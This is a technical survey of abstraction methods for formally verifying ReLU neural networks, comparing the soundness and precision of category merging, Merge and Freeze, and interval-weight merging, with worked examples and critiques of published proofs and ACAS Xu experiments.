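# Comparing the soundness and precision of neural network abstraction methods

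## What is an abstraction of a neural network, and when is it sound or precise?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. Testing cannot establish this, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and a test suite covers finitely many. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, included 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that even this many cannot rule out a faulty response to some untested input, because the network's inputs vary continuously.

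The computation needed to prove a property of a neural network can rise steeply with the network's size. One way to reduce it is abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one, the abstract network, whose behaviour covers everything the original can do. A verifier then proves the property on the abstract network. Whether this works depends on how the abstract network relates to the original, and the methods in the literature differ in this relation.

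### Networks and verification queries

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and applies an activation function. Most work on abstraction concerns the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. In matrix form, hidden layer i computes Vᵢ = ReLU(WᵢVᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights and Bᵢ the biases. The output layer does the same without the ReLU.

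*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) gives an example network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The weights from the input are 1 and −1, the weights into the output are 1 and 2, and all biases are zero, so y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). For x = 3, the hidden neurons take the values 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3, they take the values 0 and 3, and the output is 6.

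A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input, and a condition Q on its output. The query is satisfiable if some input satisfies P and its output satisfies Q. By convention, Q describes the forbidden behaviour, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds, and an answer of "satisfiable" comes with a counterexample. For the small network, let P be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and let Q be y > 2.5. The maximum of y on this interval is 2, at x = −1, so the query is unsatisfiable.

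Real properties usually involve several outputs. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), the most studied is robustness, which means that a small change to the input should not change the network's answer. The input region is then typically a box around one point, such as a photograph in which each pixel's value may change slightly, and the forbidden behaviour is that a wrong class scores higher than the right one. Elboher and colleagues turn many such properties into the simple form y > c by adding a few neurons that carry out the comparisons.

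### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron is either active, when its sum is positive and it passes the sum on, or inactive, when its sum is negative and it outputs zero. Once a solver fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function and the query becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. But n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or four for the small network above and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a network with 300 neurons.

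Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the query, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Their proof had gaps. For example, it didn't show that a violating input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, which is more encouraging for abstraction.

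So the difficulty of verification depends on the total number of neurons, and making a network narrow does not help by itself. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide, with one input between 0 and 1. Verification is easy at width one, but its complexity at widths two and three is still an open question for such inputs.

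These are worst cases, and solvers usually do better. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, settled most queries on the ACAS Xu networks after splitting on far fewer than the 300 available neurons. Still, one property took about 110 hours in total across 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four other networks.

### Soundness and precision

An abstraction is sound if a property proved on the abstract network always holds for the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, express this as the condition that if the query is unsatisfiable for the abstract network, it is unsatisfiable for the original. An over-approximation, which is an abstract network that covers every behaviour of the original and possibly others, meets this condition. When the network has a single output y and the forbidden condition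 is y > c, it is enough that the abstract output is at least as large as the original output on every input in the region, because if the abstract output never exceeds c, the original output doesn't either.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. For queries of this form, a network that always returns one million is a sound abstraction of any network whose output stays below one million. It is also very small, but we can prove almost nothing of interest with it.

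In a less extreme example, adapted from Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, the original network's output never exceeds 3 on some input region, while the abstract network's maximum output there is 5. The abstraction is sound, and a verifier can use it to prove that the original's output is at most 10. But it is too imprecise to prove that the original's output is at most 4, although that is true.

The gap between 3 and 5 is a lack of precision. An abstraction is precise if it adds little behaviour beyond the original's, so that true properties remain provable. Unlike soundness, which either holds or doesn't, precision comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the property. The same abstract network is precise enough for the threshold 10 but not for the threshold 4.

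### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

When the verifier tries to prove "at most 4" on that abstract network, it returns an input on which the abstract output is 5. On the same input the original returns at most 3. The input is a spurious counterexample: it violates the property on the abstract network and not on the original. Detecting this takes a single evaluation of the original network, so a failed proof costs little to diagnose. Elboher and colleagues build a loop around it:

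1. Build an abstract network that over-approximates the original, and put the query to the verifier.
2. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", stop. The property holds for the original.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run that input through the original. If it violates the property there too, stop. The property is false.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, refine the abstract network by splitting a merged neuron, which makes the network larger and more precise. Then put the query to the verifier again.

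In the example, refinement might lower the abstract output on the troublesome input from 5 to 3.5. If no other input gives more than 4, the next round proves the property.

This scheme, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, comes from software verification, where Microsoft used it to check Windows device drivers. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, note that for software the refinement sometimes never ends. For neural networks it does end, as long as the verifier finishes each query, because there are only finitely many merged neurons to split. At worst, the abstract network grows back into the original, and the user has to run every intermediate query as well as the full one. A coarse first abstraction is quick to check but likely to fail, while a more cautious one saves less time per query, so the faster choice has to be found by experiment.

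### The other meaning of abstraction

In this literature, "abstraction" can also mean simplifying the set of values that neurons can take, rather than the network itself. Many verifiers push a whole set of inputs through the unchanged network, layer by layer, keeping at each layer a simple set that contains every value the neurons can take. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) stress in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* that set propagation does not produce a smaller network that can be inspected or reused.

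The simplest sets are intervals. In the small network, with x between −1 and 1, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 3. The true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because the two hidden neurons are never positive at the same time, and separate intervals cannot represent that. Interval propagation therefore fails to prove y ≤ 2.5.

A zonotope can retain part of the relation between neurons. It is a set made of a centre point plus a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1, and it retains part of the relation because neurons can share coefficients. Since a ReLU bends, the verifier encloses it in a strip around a straight line. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is always within 1/4 of z/2 + 1/4. The first hidden neuron is then x/2 + 1/4, give or take 1/4, and the second is −x/2 + 1/4, give or take 1/4. Adding the first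 to twice the second gives y = −x/2 + 3/4, give or take 3/4, because the terms in x partly cancel. The output therefore lies between −0.5 and 2. The upper bound is now exact, so the verifier can prove that y ≤ 2.5.

However, the lower bound is worse than the interval's lower bound of 0. The 2023 survey *When to Trust AI* lists intervals, zonotopes and polytopes in order of increasing precision, which is best read as a tendency with exceptions.

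### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier always returns true or false, while an incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Both must be sound, so a proof from either is valid. Interval propagation is incomplete, as its failure to prove y ≤ 2.5 shows, but a verifier can prove this bound by splitting the input region in two. For x between −1 and 0, the first hidden neuron is always 0 and the intervals give an output between 0 and 2. For x between 0 and 1, the second hidden neuron is always 0 and the output lies between 0 and 1, so the two cases together give the exact output range.

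Branch and bound splits a problem until the bounds on each piece are tight enough, and current tools rely on it heavily. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these tools, PyRAT, which combines zonotopes with branch and bound and is complete for ReLU networks. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

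An abstract network still needs a back-end verifier, which may itself use set propagation, so one tool can combine both kinds of abstraction. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier that succeeded Reluplex. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) used zonotopes. The choice of verifier affects how to interpret a failed proof. If a complete verifier can't prove a true property within the time limit, the abstract network is probably too imprecise or still too large. When a proof with zonotopes fails, the network may be precise enough but the propagation too loose.

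Abstraction can also lose completeness. A complete verifier gives a definite answer about the abstract network, but a "satisfiable" answer is inconclusive for the original network until someone checks the counterexample on it. If the counterexample is spurious, only refinement can restore a definite answer.

### Smaller networks that do not count

Other ways to shrink a network include pruning, which deletes weights or neurons that seem to matter little; quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits; and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The resulting network may agree with the original on nearly every test input, but that is not enough for verification, because an input on which they disagree may be a dangerous one. Ladner and Althoff exclude pruning and quantization because they lack formal error bounds. Chau and colleagues raise the same objection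 to distillation, arguing that without a formal link between the two networks, verifying the small one does not help verify the large one.

A pruned network can be used to verify the original if there is a proven bound on how much their outputs differ. Suppose the outputs are proven to differ by at most 0.5 everywhere in the input region. If a verifier then shows that the pruned network's output never exceeds 3.2, the original's output never exceeds 3.7, so the property "at most 4" holds for the original. The bound must hold over the whole region, and comparing the networks on a sample of inputs does not prove that it does.

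A network can be made smaller without losing precision. In *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) look for ReLU neurons that are either active or inactive throughout the input region. They delete the inactive neurons. The active ones behave linearly, so they can be replaced with a few new neurons. The reduced network gives the same outputs as the original throughout the region, and in their experiments it had 10.6 times fewer ReLU neurons on average. Shrinking the network further by merging neurons whose state changes requires over-approximation.

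### The test networks and the open question

Three names recur in the experiments. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft whether and how sharply to turn. Each has 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 hidden neurons in six layers. MNIST is a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and classifiers trained on it have 784 inputs. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and its classifiers have 3,072 inputs. Two papers that report results on the same dataset may have tested quite different networks.

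A user with a network too large to verify wants to know which method gives the most precise sound abstraction for a given size and amount of computation. Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder (2025), in *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks*, survey ten years of methods from the formal verification conferences alone. But the published results do not show which is best, because each set of figures depends on a network, a back-end and a measure that the others do not share. Elboher and colleagues timed Marabou on ACAS Xu, while Ladner and Althoff propagated zonotopes through image classifiers. Chau and colleagues measured how much the outputs of the original and abstract networks differ on data, and did not compare their method with verifiers because it is not a verifier. The methods may also give different guarantees.

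## How does merging neurons by their effect on the output give an upper bound?

Category merging, the method of Elboher and colleagues, guarantees that the abstract network's output is at least as large as the original's on every input, which is enough to make the abstraction sound. The method merges only neurons that affect the output in the same direction, and it chooses the merged neuron's weights so that merging never lowers the output. This argument works only if the values entering the merged neurons are never negative, but a network's own inputs can be negative.

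### Building the property into one output

The method needs a network with a single output y and a forbidden condition of the form y > c. With several outputs, raising a neuron's value may raise one output and lower another, so no single direction of change is guaranteed to raise them all.

Elboher and colleagues solve this by adding a few neurons. Suppose a network has outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the forbidden condition is that y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₃. They add two neurons, t₁ = ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and t₂ = ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a new output z = t₁ + t₂. Neither t₁ nor t₂ can be negative, so z is positive exactly when at least one of them is, and the forbidden condition becomes z > 0. For a digit classifier, checking robustness means determining whether any of the nine wrong digits can outscore the right one, which requires nine such neurons and a sum.

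The extra neurons add little overhead, but they make the abstract network specific to the property. A query with a different output condition needs a new output, and the merging has to be redone from the start.

### Splitting neurons into four categories

Increasing a hidden neuron's value often raises the output along some paths through the network and lowers it along others, so the method splits neurons before it merges any. Each copy keeps all of the original neuron's incoming weights and therefore has the same value. The copies divide the original's outgoing weights among them, so the network's output doesn't change.

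The method first splits each neuron by sign, so that one copy takes the positive outgoing weights and the other takes the negative ones. It then splits the copies by their effect on the output, working backwards from the last layer. A neuron is increasing if raising its value never lowers the output, and decreasing if lowering its value never lowers the output. The output neuron is increasing. In each earlier layer, a copy with positive weights is increasing if it feeds only increasing neurons, and decreasing if it feeds only decreasing ones. The reverse holds for a copy with negative weights. If a copy feeds both kinds, the method splits it again.

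*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a neuron with three outgoing weights: 2 to an increasing neuron, 4 to a decreasing neuron, and −1 to another increasing neuron. The four-category scheme splits it into three copies with one weight each. The copy with weight 2 is increasing and the other two are decreasing.

In the worst case, every hidden neuron becomes four. An ACAS Xu network then grows from 300 hidden neurons to 1,200, so merging has to remove three quarters of them to get back to the original size.

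### The merge rule and its proof

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same hidden layer and the same category. The new neuron's weights follow two rules:

- From each neuron in the previous layer, the incoming weight is the larger of the two old weights if the merged neurons are increasing, and the smaller if they are decreasing.
- To each neuron in the next layer, the outgoing weight is the sum of the two old weights.

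Two increasing neurons with incoming weights aₚ and bₚ have the values h₁ = ReLU(Σ aₚxₚ) and h₂ = ReLU(Σ bₚxₚ), where xₚ are the values of the neurons that feed into them. Merging them gives a neuron with the value m = ReLU(Σ max(aₚ, bₚ)xₚ). If no xₚ is negative, each term in this sum is at least as large as the matching terms in the other two. Since ReLU is non-decreasing, m is at least as large as both h₁ and h₂.

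Suppose the old neurons had outgoing weights u and w to some neuron in the next layer. The merged neuron contributes (u + w)m, which is what the old pair would contribute if both had the value m. Merging therefore has the same effect as raising both neurons to m, and because both are increasing, the output can't fall. For decreasing neurons, merging takes the minimum, which lowers both values, so the output again can't fall.

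The merged neuron belongs to the same category as the pair it replaces, so it can be merged again. Merging until no more merges are possible, which Elboher and colleagues call abstraction to saturation, leaves at most four neurons per hidden layer, or 24 hidden neurons in an ACAS Xu network.

### A worked example

Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule with three increasing neurons whose incoming weights from x₁ and x₂ are (1, −2) for v₁, (4, −1) for v₂ and (2, −3) for v₃. The outgoing weights of v₁ and v₂ add up to 8, and the outgoing weight of v₃ is 4. Merging all three gives a neuron with incoming weights (4, −1) and outgoing weight 12, so the output becomes 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂).

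Every merge removes one neuron, so the method picks the pair whose weights are closest, measured by the largest gap between matching incoming weights. This gap is 3 for v₁ and v₂, 2 for v₂ and v₃, and 1 for v₁ and v₃. The method therefore merges v₁ and v₃ first, into a neuron with incoming weights (2, −2).

Suppose that v₁, v₂ and v₃ have all been merged and the verifier returns a spurious counterexample at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. On this input the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has the value 4. To choose a neuron to split off, the method compares each original neuron with the merged one and multiplies the gap in incoming weight by the gap in value. Each neuron's largest product is 3 × 3 = 9 for v₁, 0 for v₂ and 2 × 2 = 4 for v₃. The method therefore splits off v₁ and keeps v₂ and v₃ together, although v₁ and v₃ were the first to be merged.

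This score leaves out the outgoing weights, so using it doesn't always lead to the most useful split. Splitting off v₃ would lower the abstract output on this input by 8, while splitting off v₁ would lower it by three times v₁'s outgoing weight, so v₁ is the better choice only if that weight is above 8/3. A poor choice leads to extra rounds of refinement but does not affect soundness.

### Negative inputs can break the bound

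The proof works only if the values entering the merged neurons are non-negative. This is always true from the second hidden layer onwards, because those values are ReLU outputs. But the first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which may be negative.

The upper bound can fail when an input is negative, because the larger weight then gives the smaller product. For example, suppose two neurons in the same category read a single input with weights −1 and −0.8, and both have outgoing weight 1. The rule merges them into one neuron with incoming weight −0.8 and outgoing weight 2. On the input −1, the original network outputs 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, but the merged network outputs 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. A verifier using the merged network would wrongly conclude that the original output never exceeds 1.7 for inputs between −1 and 1.

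Elboher and colleagues state their lemma for every input and omit the proof. The condition that incoming values be nonnegative appears only in a figure caption, where they justify one inequality by noting that x₁ and x₂ are ReLU outputs. The only restrictions they state on merging are that the neurons share a layer and a category, with no exception for the first hidden layer. Liu and colleagues also state their version of the lemma for every input, without the nonnegativity condition. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) state the condition explicitly in a proof in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, again justifying it by noting that the incoming values are ReLU outputs.

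The implementations may handle the first layer safely, but the papers do not show that they do. The README for *NARv*, the tool Liu and colleagues released, does not mention the sign of inputs. The sign matters for the ACAS Xu experiments because their normalized inputs can be negative. Image classifiers are safer, as long as the input region contains no negative pixel values.

Biases are easier to handle. Elboher and colleagues set them all to zero and say this loses no generality. One can also treat a bias as the weight from an extra neuron whose value is always 1. Since 1 is positive, the merge rule applies, so the merged neuron takes the larger bias for increasing neurons and the smaller for decreasing ones. Liu and colleagues use this rule.

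It also offers a way to repair the first layer. If every input has a lower bound in the input region, we can measure each input from that bound, so that it starts at 0, and adjust the biases to compensate. In the failing example, write x = x′ − 1, where x′ is never negative. The two neurons now have weights −1 and −0.8 and biases 1 and 0.8, and they merge into a neuron with weight −0.8 and bias 1. At x = −1 the merged network gives 2, which is above 1.8 as required. The abstract network is then valid only for inputs at or above the chosen lower bounds. A simpler repair is to leave the first hidden layer unmerged, which in an ACAS Xu network keeps 50 of the 300 hidden neurons.

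### The first experiments on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues compared two ways of building the first abstract network, abstraction to saturation and indicator-guided abstraction. The indicator-guided method samples some inputs from the region and stops merging as soon as the abstract network violates the property on one of them. Saturation was almost always faster, although they had expected the more cautious indicator-guided method to be. They suggest that Marabou solves the coarse networks so quickly that extra rounds of refinement add little time.

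In the saturation runs that finished, the abstract network that settled the query had 268.8 neurons on average, or 87% of the original's 310 (counting inputs and outputs). This is a modest reduction, and the average excludes the runs that timed out, where refinement may have produced larger networks.

They then compared the saturation version with plain Marabou on 90 queries (two properties on each of the 45 networks), with a limit of 20 hours per query. The version with abstraction solved 58 and plain Marabou solved 35. On the queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with abstraction and 63,671 without it, a factor of about 61. The final abstract networks had 385 neurons on average, a remaining fraction of 1.24, so they were larger than the originals. They were still easier to verify, presumably because many of the original neurons were still merged, so the number of neurons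 is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

Plain Marabou solved 893 of 900 robustness queries, and the version with abstraction solved 805, which is 88 fewer. On the 805 queries that both solved, abstraction cut the median time from 15.07 seconds to 0.026, with a remaining fraction of 0.34.

### Merge and Freeze

Liu and colleagues changed both the splitting and the merging. They split neurons only into increasing and decreasing ones, ignoring the sign of the outgoing weights. In their example neuron, the weights 4 and −1 can stay on one copy because both make it decreasing. The merge rule still works because its proof depends only on whether the neurons are increasing or decreasing. The network at most doubles in size instead of quadrupling.

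They added a second operation, Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. An increasing neuron becomes its upper bound on the input region, and a decreasing neuron becomes its lower bound. The constant then moves into the next layer's biases, and the neuron disappears. Freeze needs no condition on signs, but the result is valid only on that input region.

Freezing can be much more precise than merging when two neurons have very different weights. In one of their examples, the original output on the input (1, 1) is 5. Merging the two hidden neurons raises it to 15, while freezing one of them at its upper bound of 2 raises it only to 7. At each step, their tool picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value, then merges or freezes it, depending on which it estimates will lose less accuracy.

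Refinement must account for the order in which neurons were merged. Order doesn't matter within a layer, but Liu and colleagues show that it can change the abstract network when the merges are in adjacent layers. The original method, by Elboher and colleagues, assumes that the abstract network depends only on which neurons are grouped together. Suppose two increasing neurons feed two others, with weights 1 and 0 from the first and 0 and 1 from the second. Merging the later pair first gives each earlier neuron an outgoing weight of 1, and merging the earlier pair then adds these weights to give 2. Merging the earlier pair first gives sums of 1 and 1, and merging the later pair then takes their maximum, which is 1. Both results are sound, but the second is tighter. Liu and colleagues' tool therefore records which merges depend on which, and undoes a merge only when no remaining merge depends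 on it.

Liu and colleagues reran the original tool and compared it with their own on ACAS Xu robustness queries, with a one-hour limit. The table shows the number of queries solved out of 900 and, in brackets, the average number of hidden neurons in the final network. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

| Size of input change | Original tool, saturation | Original tool, indicator-guided | Merge and Freeze |
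|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 (828) | 892 (860) | 888 (271) |
| 0.02 | 731 (824) | 815 (882) | 881 (210) |
| 0.03 | 368 (784) | 497 (887) | 893 (212) |
| 0.04 | 233 (684) | 327 (884) | 886 (229) |

Merge and Freeze is clearly better on all but the smallest changes. Its remaining fraction is between 0.70 and 0.90, while the original tool's is above 2 in every row. The indicator-guided strategy also outperforms saturation throughout, which is the reverse of the earlier finding.

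Oddly, saturation solved only 233 queries here, though it had solved 805 of 900 in the earlier experiment with a larger input change of 0.1. The choice of queries is a likelier reason than the shorter time limit. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs on which the best advisory was far ahead of the runner-up, and asked only whether the runner-up could overtake it. The time limit can't explain much of the difference, because the median runtime in the earlier experiment was 0.026 seconds.

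The comparison with unabstracted verifiers used image classifiers. On an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, plain Marabou was faster for the smallest input change, averaging 60 seconds against 100 for Merge and Freeze with Marabou. For the largest change, Merge and Freeze with Marabou solved 20 of 25 queries within ten hours each, while Marabou alone solved 7. On a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons, Merge and Freeze raised the number of queries Marabou solved from 16 to 34 out of 48. With Planet, another complete verifier, the number solved rose from 1 to 21. Abstraction helped most on the hard queries, but in the earlier robustness experiment it failed to solve some queries that plain Marabou could. All these networks are fully connected. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) applies abstraction and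 refinement to convolutional networks.

### Saving work between refinements

After each refinement, the original tool starts the next verifier query from scratch. *CLEVEREST*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, avoids some of these queries. It first searches for a counterexample with a standard adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradient towards a violation, because counterexamples are easy to find on a coarse abstract network. It calls the verifier only when the attack fails. It solved 62 of 90 ACAS Xu queries, while the original tool solved 41. On the queries that both solved, it cut the average time from 3,584 seconds to 2,076.

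Residual reasoning, a method from a 2022 paper by Elboher, Cohen and colleagues, reuses part of the failed search. Marabou splits the search into cases by whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and rules out cases that cannot contain a violation. If it has ruled out every case in which a particular merged increasing neuron is active, and refinement then splits that neuron into v₁ and v₂, it can skip the cases in which both are active. The merged neuron's weighted sum is at least as large as either of theirs, so it would have been active too, and the abstract output would have been at least as high. Any violation in those cases would therefore have shown up in the earlier search.

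By the same reasoning, a single active half is enough to make the merged neuron active, so the rule could exclude more cases than it does. The rule also applies only if the verifier made the same guesses in both searches for the other neurons in that layer and in earlier ones. In later layers, the verifier must also have set every increasing neuron to active and every decreasing one to inactive.

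The gains were small. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, timeouts fell from 125 to 102, and the new version was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. It spent nearly a tenth of its running time on bookkeeping. It also requires changes to the verifier, whereas the original method works with any unmodified verifier.

Later work has also reused failed searches outside category merging. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that records impossible combinations of neuron states and reuses them in related queries on the same network. Elboher and colleagues list residual reasoning as a future addition to their 2025 proof-production framework, which builds on bucket merging. Bucket merging replaces neurons with an interval when their output ranges are similar.

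### Raising the threshold

Merging raises the output, so it seems reasonable to raise the threshold too. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) do this in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* by computing a lower bound L on the abstract network's output and an upper bound U on the original's. If L is larger than U, merging has added at least L − U on every input, so the threshold can rise from c to c + L − U without losing soundness.

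In their example, the input lies between 20 and 21, the original network's output never exceeds 714, and the property to prove is that it never exceeds 800. The merged network returns between 1,400 and 1,470, so the ordinary method finds a spurious counterexample and has to refine all the way back to the original network. With L = 1,400 and U = 714, the threshold rises by 686 to 1,486, and the merged network's output stays below it.

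However, U = 714 already proves that the output never exceeds 800, without any abstract network. In general, if the abstract network passes the raised threshold, its outputs are all at most c + L − U. They are also all at least L, so U is at most c, which already proves the property. If U is greater than c, the raised threshold is below L, so every input in the region is a counterexample on the abstract network. As described, then, raising the threshold can't prove anything that the bounds hadn't already proved.

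The new tool nevertheless reportedly finished far more queries than the original across ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks (2,674 against 1,618). Cohen and colleagues credit the raised threshold, which removes spurious counterexamples, but the bounds themselves are a more plausible cause. The new tool finished 851 ACAS Xu queries with tight bounds. With the loosest bounds, from interval propagation, it finished 397, the same number as the original. Running the bound computation and then plain Marabou, without abstraction, would show how much the abstraction contributes. The gains were also uneven. On one MNIST network the new tool finished fewer queries than the original (529 against 595), and it was slower on most of the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved.

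The baseline's results also vary between papers. With 20 robustness queries for each ACAS Xu network and a two-hour limit, the original tool timed out on 501 queries in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, but on only 116 of 900 in the residual reasoning experiments. Gains over this tool therefore can't be compared across papers.

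## How do interval weights and biases enclose a network's output?

Interval methods bound every output from above and below, whereas category merging bounds one output from above and must start again for each new output condition. Some weights and biases in the interval methods' abstract networks are intervals, so a single input produces a set of possible outputs that always contains the original network's output. If no input in the region produces a set containing a forbidden output, the original network satisfies the property.

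Either the weights or the biases can be intervals. Interval weights can give a guarantee for every possible input. Bucket merging uses interval biases, which give a guarantee only for a chosen input region but can bound the output much more tightly there.

### Merging weights into intervals

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, divide each hidden layer into groups and merge each group into one neuron. Any grouping is allowed, and no neuron has to be split first. The connection from one merged neuron to another gets the interval

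[n · min w, n · max w],

where w ranges over all the original weights between the two groups and n is the number of neurons in the first group. The bias interval runs from the lowest to the highest bias in the group. In one of their examples, two neurons feed two others with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, so the merged connection gets the interval [14, 22].

The factor n accounts for the n separate contributions that the merged neuron replaces. Suppose an input of 1 reaches two hidden neurons with weight 1 each, and both pass it on with weight 1, so the original output is 2. Without the factor, every merged weight is exactly 1 and the abstract network returns 1, which does not enclose the original output.

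Merging loses precision in the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). Its two hidden neurons become one, with incoming weight [−1, 1] and outgoing weight 2 × [1, 2] = [2, 4]. For x between −1 and 1, the merged neuron takes values from 0 to 1, so the output ranges from 0 to 4. The true maximum is 2, and interval propagation through the unmerged network gives an upper bound of 3.

The loss can compound in deeper networks. Suppose each layer has 50 neurons, all merged into one, and the original weights lie between −1 and 1. If one merged neuron's output can reach 1, the next one's can reach 50 and the one after that 2,500.

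### Why the original output is inside

The proof works by averages. Suppose n neurons in a group have the values v₁, …, vₙ and send them to some neuron in the next layer with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Together they contribute Σ wᵢvᵢ. Let the merged neuron take their average value v̄, and give its outgoing connection the weight

w = Σ wᵢvᵢ / v̄.

The merged neuron then contributes wv̄, the same amount. If no vᵢ is negative, w is n times a weighted average of the original weights, so it lies between n·min wᵢ and n·max wᵢ, inside the interval. If all the values are zero, any weight works.

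A merged neuron in the next layer can also take the average value of its own group. Its incoming weights can be any mixture of the weights of the neurons it replaces, so its weighted sum can be anything between their smallest and largest sums. Since ReLU is continuous, its output can be anything between their smallest and largest outputs, including the average. The same argument applies layer by layer up to the output neurons, which the method never merges, so the result is exactly the original output.

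In the small network, the hidden values at x = 1 are 1 and 0. An incoming weight of 0.5 gives the merged neuron their average, 0.5, and an outgoing weight of 2 then gives the correct output of 1. At x = −1, an incoming weight of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of 4 give the correct output of 2. Different inputs need different weights, so the abstract network has to keep the whole intervals.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the averaging step for all real numbers, but it can fail for negative ones. With values 1 and −1 and weights 1 and 0, the contribution is 1 but the average is 0, so no weight on the average can reproduce the contribution. The theorem still holds because the merged neurons are ReLU neurons, which never output negative values. The network's inputs can be negative, but the method doesn't merge them, so it avoids the first-layer problem of category merging.

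### Computing the output range

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal find the output range with mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimization with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The product of an unknown weight and an unknown value is not linear, but if a value x is non-negative and its weight lies between l and u, the product can be anything from l·x to u·x. Each neuron therefore needs only constraints that use the endpoints, plus one variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the ReLU is active. Maximizing and minimizing each output gives its range.

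If an input x is negative, l·x is larger than u·x, so the constraints contradict each other. For the merged small network with x between −1 and −0.5, the encoding as published has no solution, so a solver would find no reachable output and every property would appear to hold. The repairs for category merging also work here. They are measuring each input from its lower bound, which widens the bias intervals, or leaving the first hidden layer unmerged.

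The method was tested on an ACAS Xu network, with abstractions of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 neurons and 30 random groupings for each size. Larger abstractions gave tighter upper bounds, but the solving time rose steeply, and the solver (Gurobi) never finished on the unmerged network. The upper bound also depended heavily on the grouping, varying by a factor of two between random groupings at the smallest size. The experiment measured output ranges but did not try to prove any ACAS Xu property, so it doesn't show whether the ranges are tight enough to be useful.

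Some methods bound such a network with less computation. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) handles intervals on inputs, weights and biases together, using a property called mixed monotonicity. The method uses a function g(x, x̂) that increases with x, decreases with x̂, and equals the network's output f(x) when the two arguments are the same. For inputs between a and b, the output then lies between g(a, b) and g(b, a), so two evaluations are enough. For the unmerged small network, g(x, x̂) = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x̂) meets these conditions and gives the range 0 to 3 for inputs between −1 and 1.

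*Safety verification of AI models and other AI works at ESTAS lab* (Meyer, 2024) compares mixed monotonicity with symbolic interval propagation, which tracks each neuron's bounds as formulas in the inputs. When the weights are intervals, mixed monotonicity gives tighter bounds, and the computation it needs grows polynomially instead of exponentially. Meyer listed combining mixed monotonicity with merged networks as future work.

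### Activation functions other than ReLU

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, worked out which activation functions allow this kind of merging. They proved that it is sound if every activation function meets two conditions:

- Its output is never negative.
- For any list of inputs, some point between the smallest and the largest gives the average of their outputs.

Every continuous function meets the averaging condition. Neither condition can be dropped. If a function gives both positive and negative outputs, or fails the averaging condition, there is provably some network and some grouping for which the abstraction does not enclose the original network's output.

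Their counterexamples use a network with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, which apply the activation function to x and −x respectively. The outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ and y₃ = h₂. Merging h₁ and h₂ gives a single neuron whose outgoing weight is exactly 2 to y₁ and the interval [0, 2] to both y₂ and y₃.

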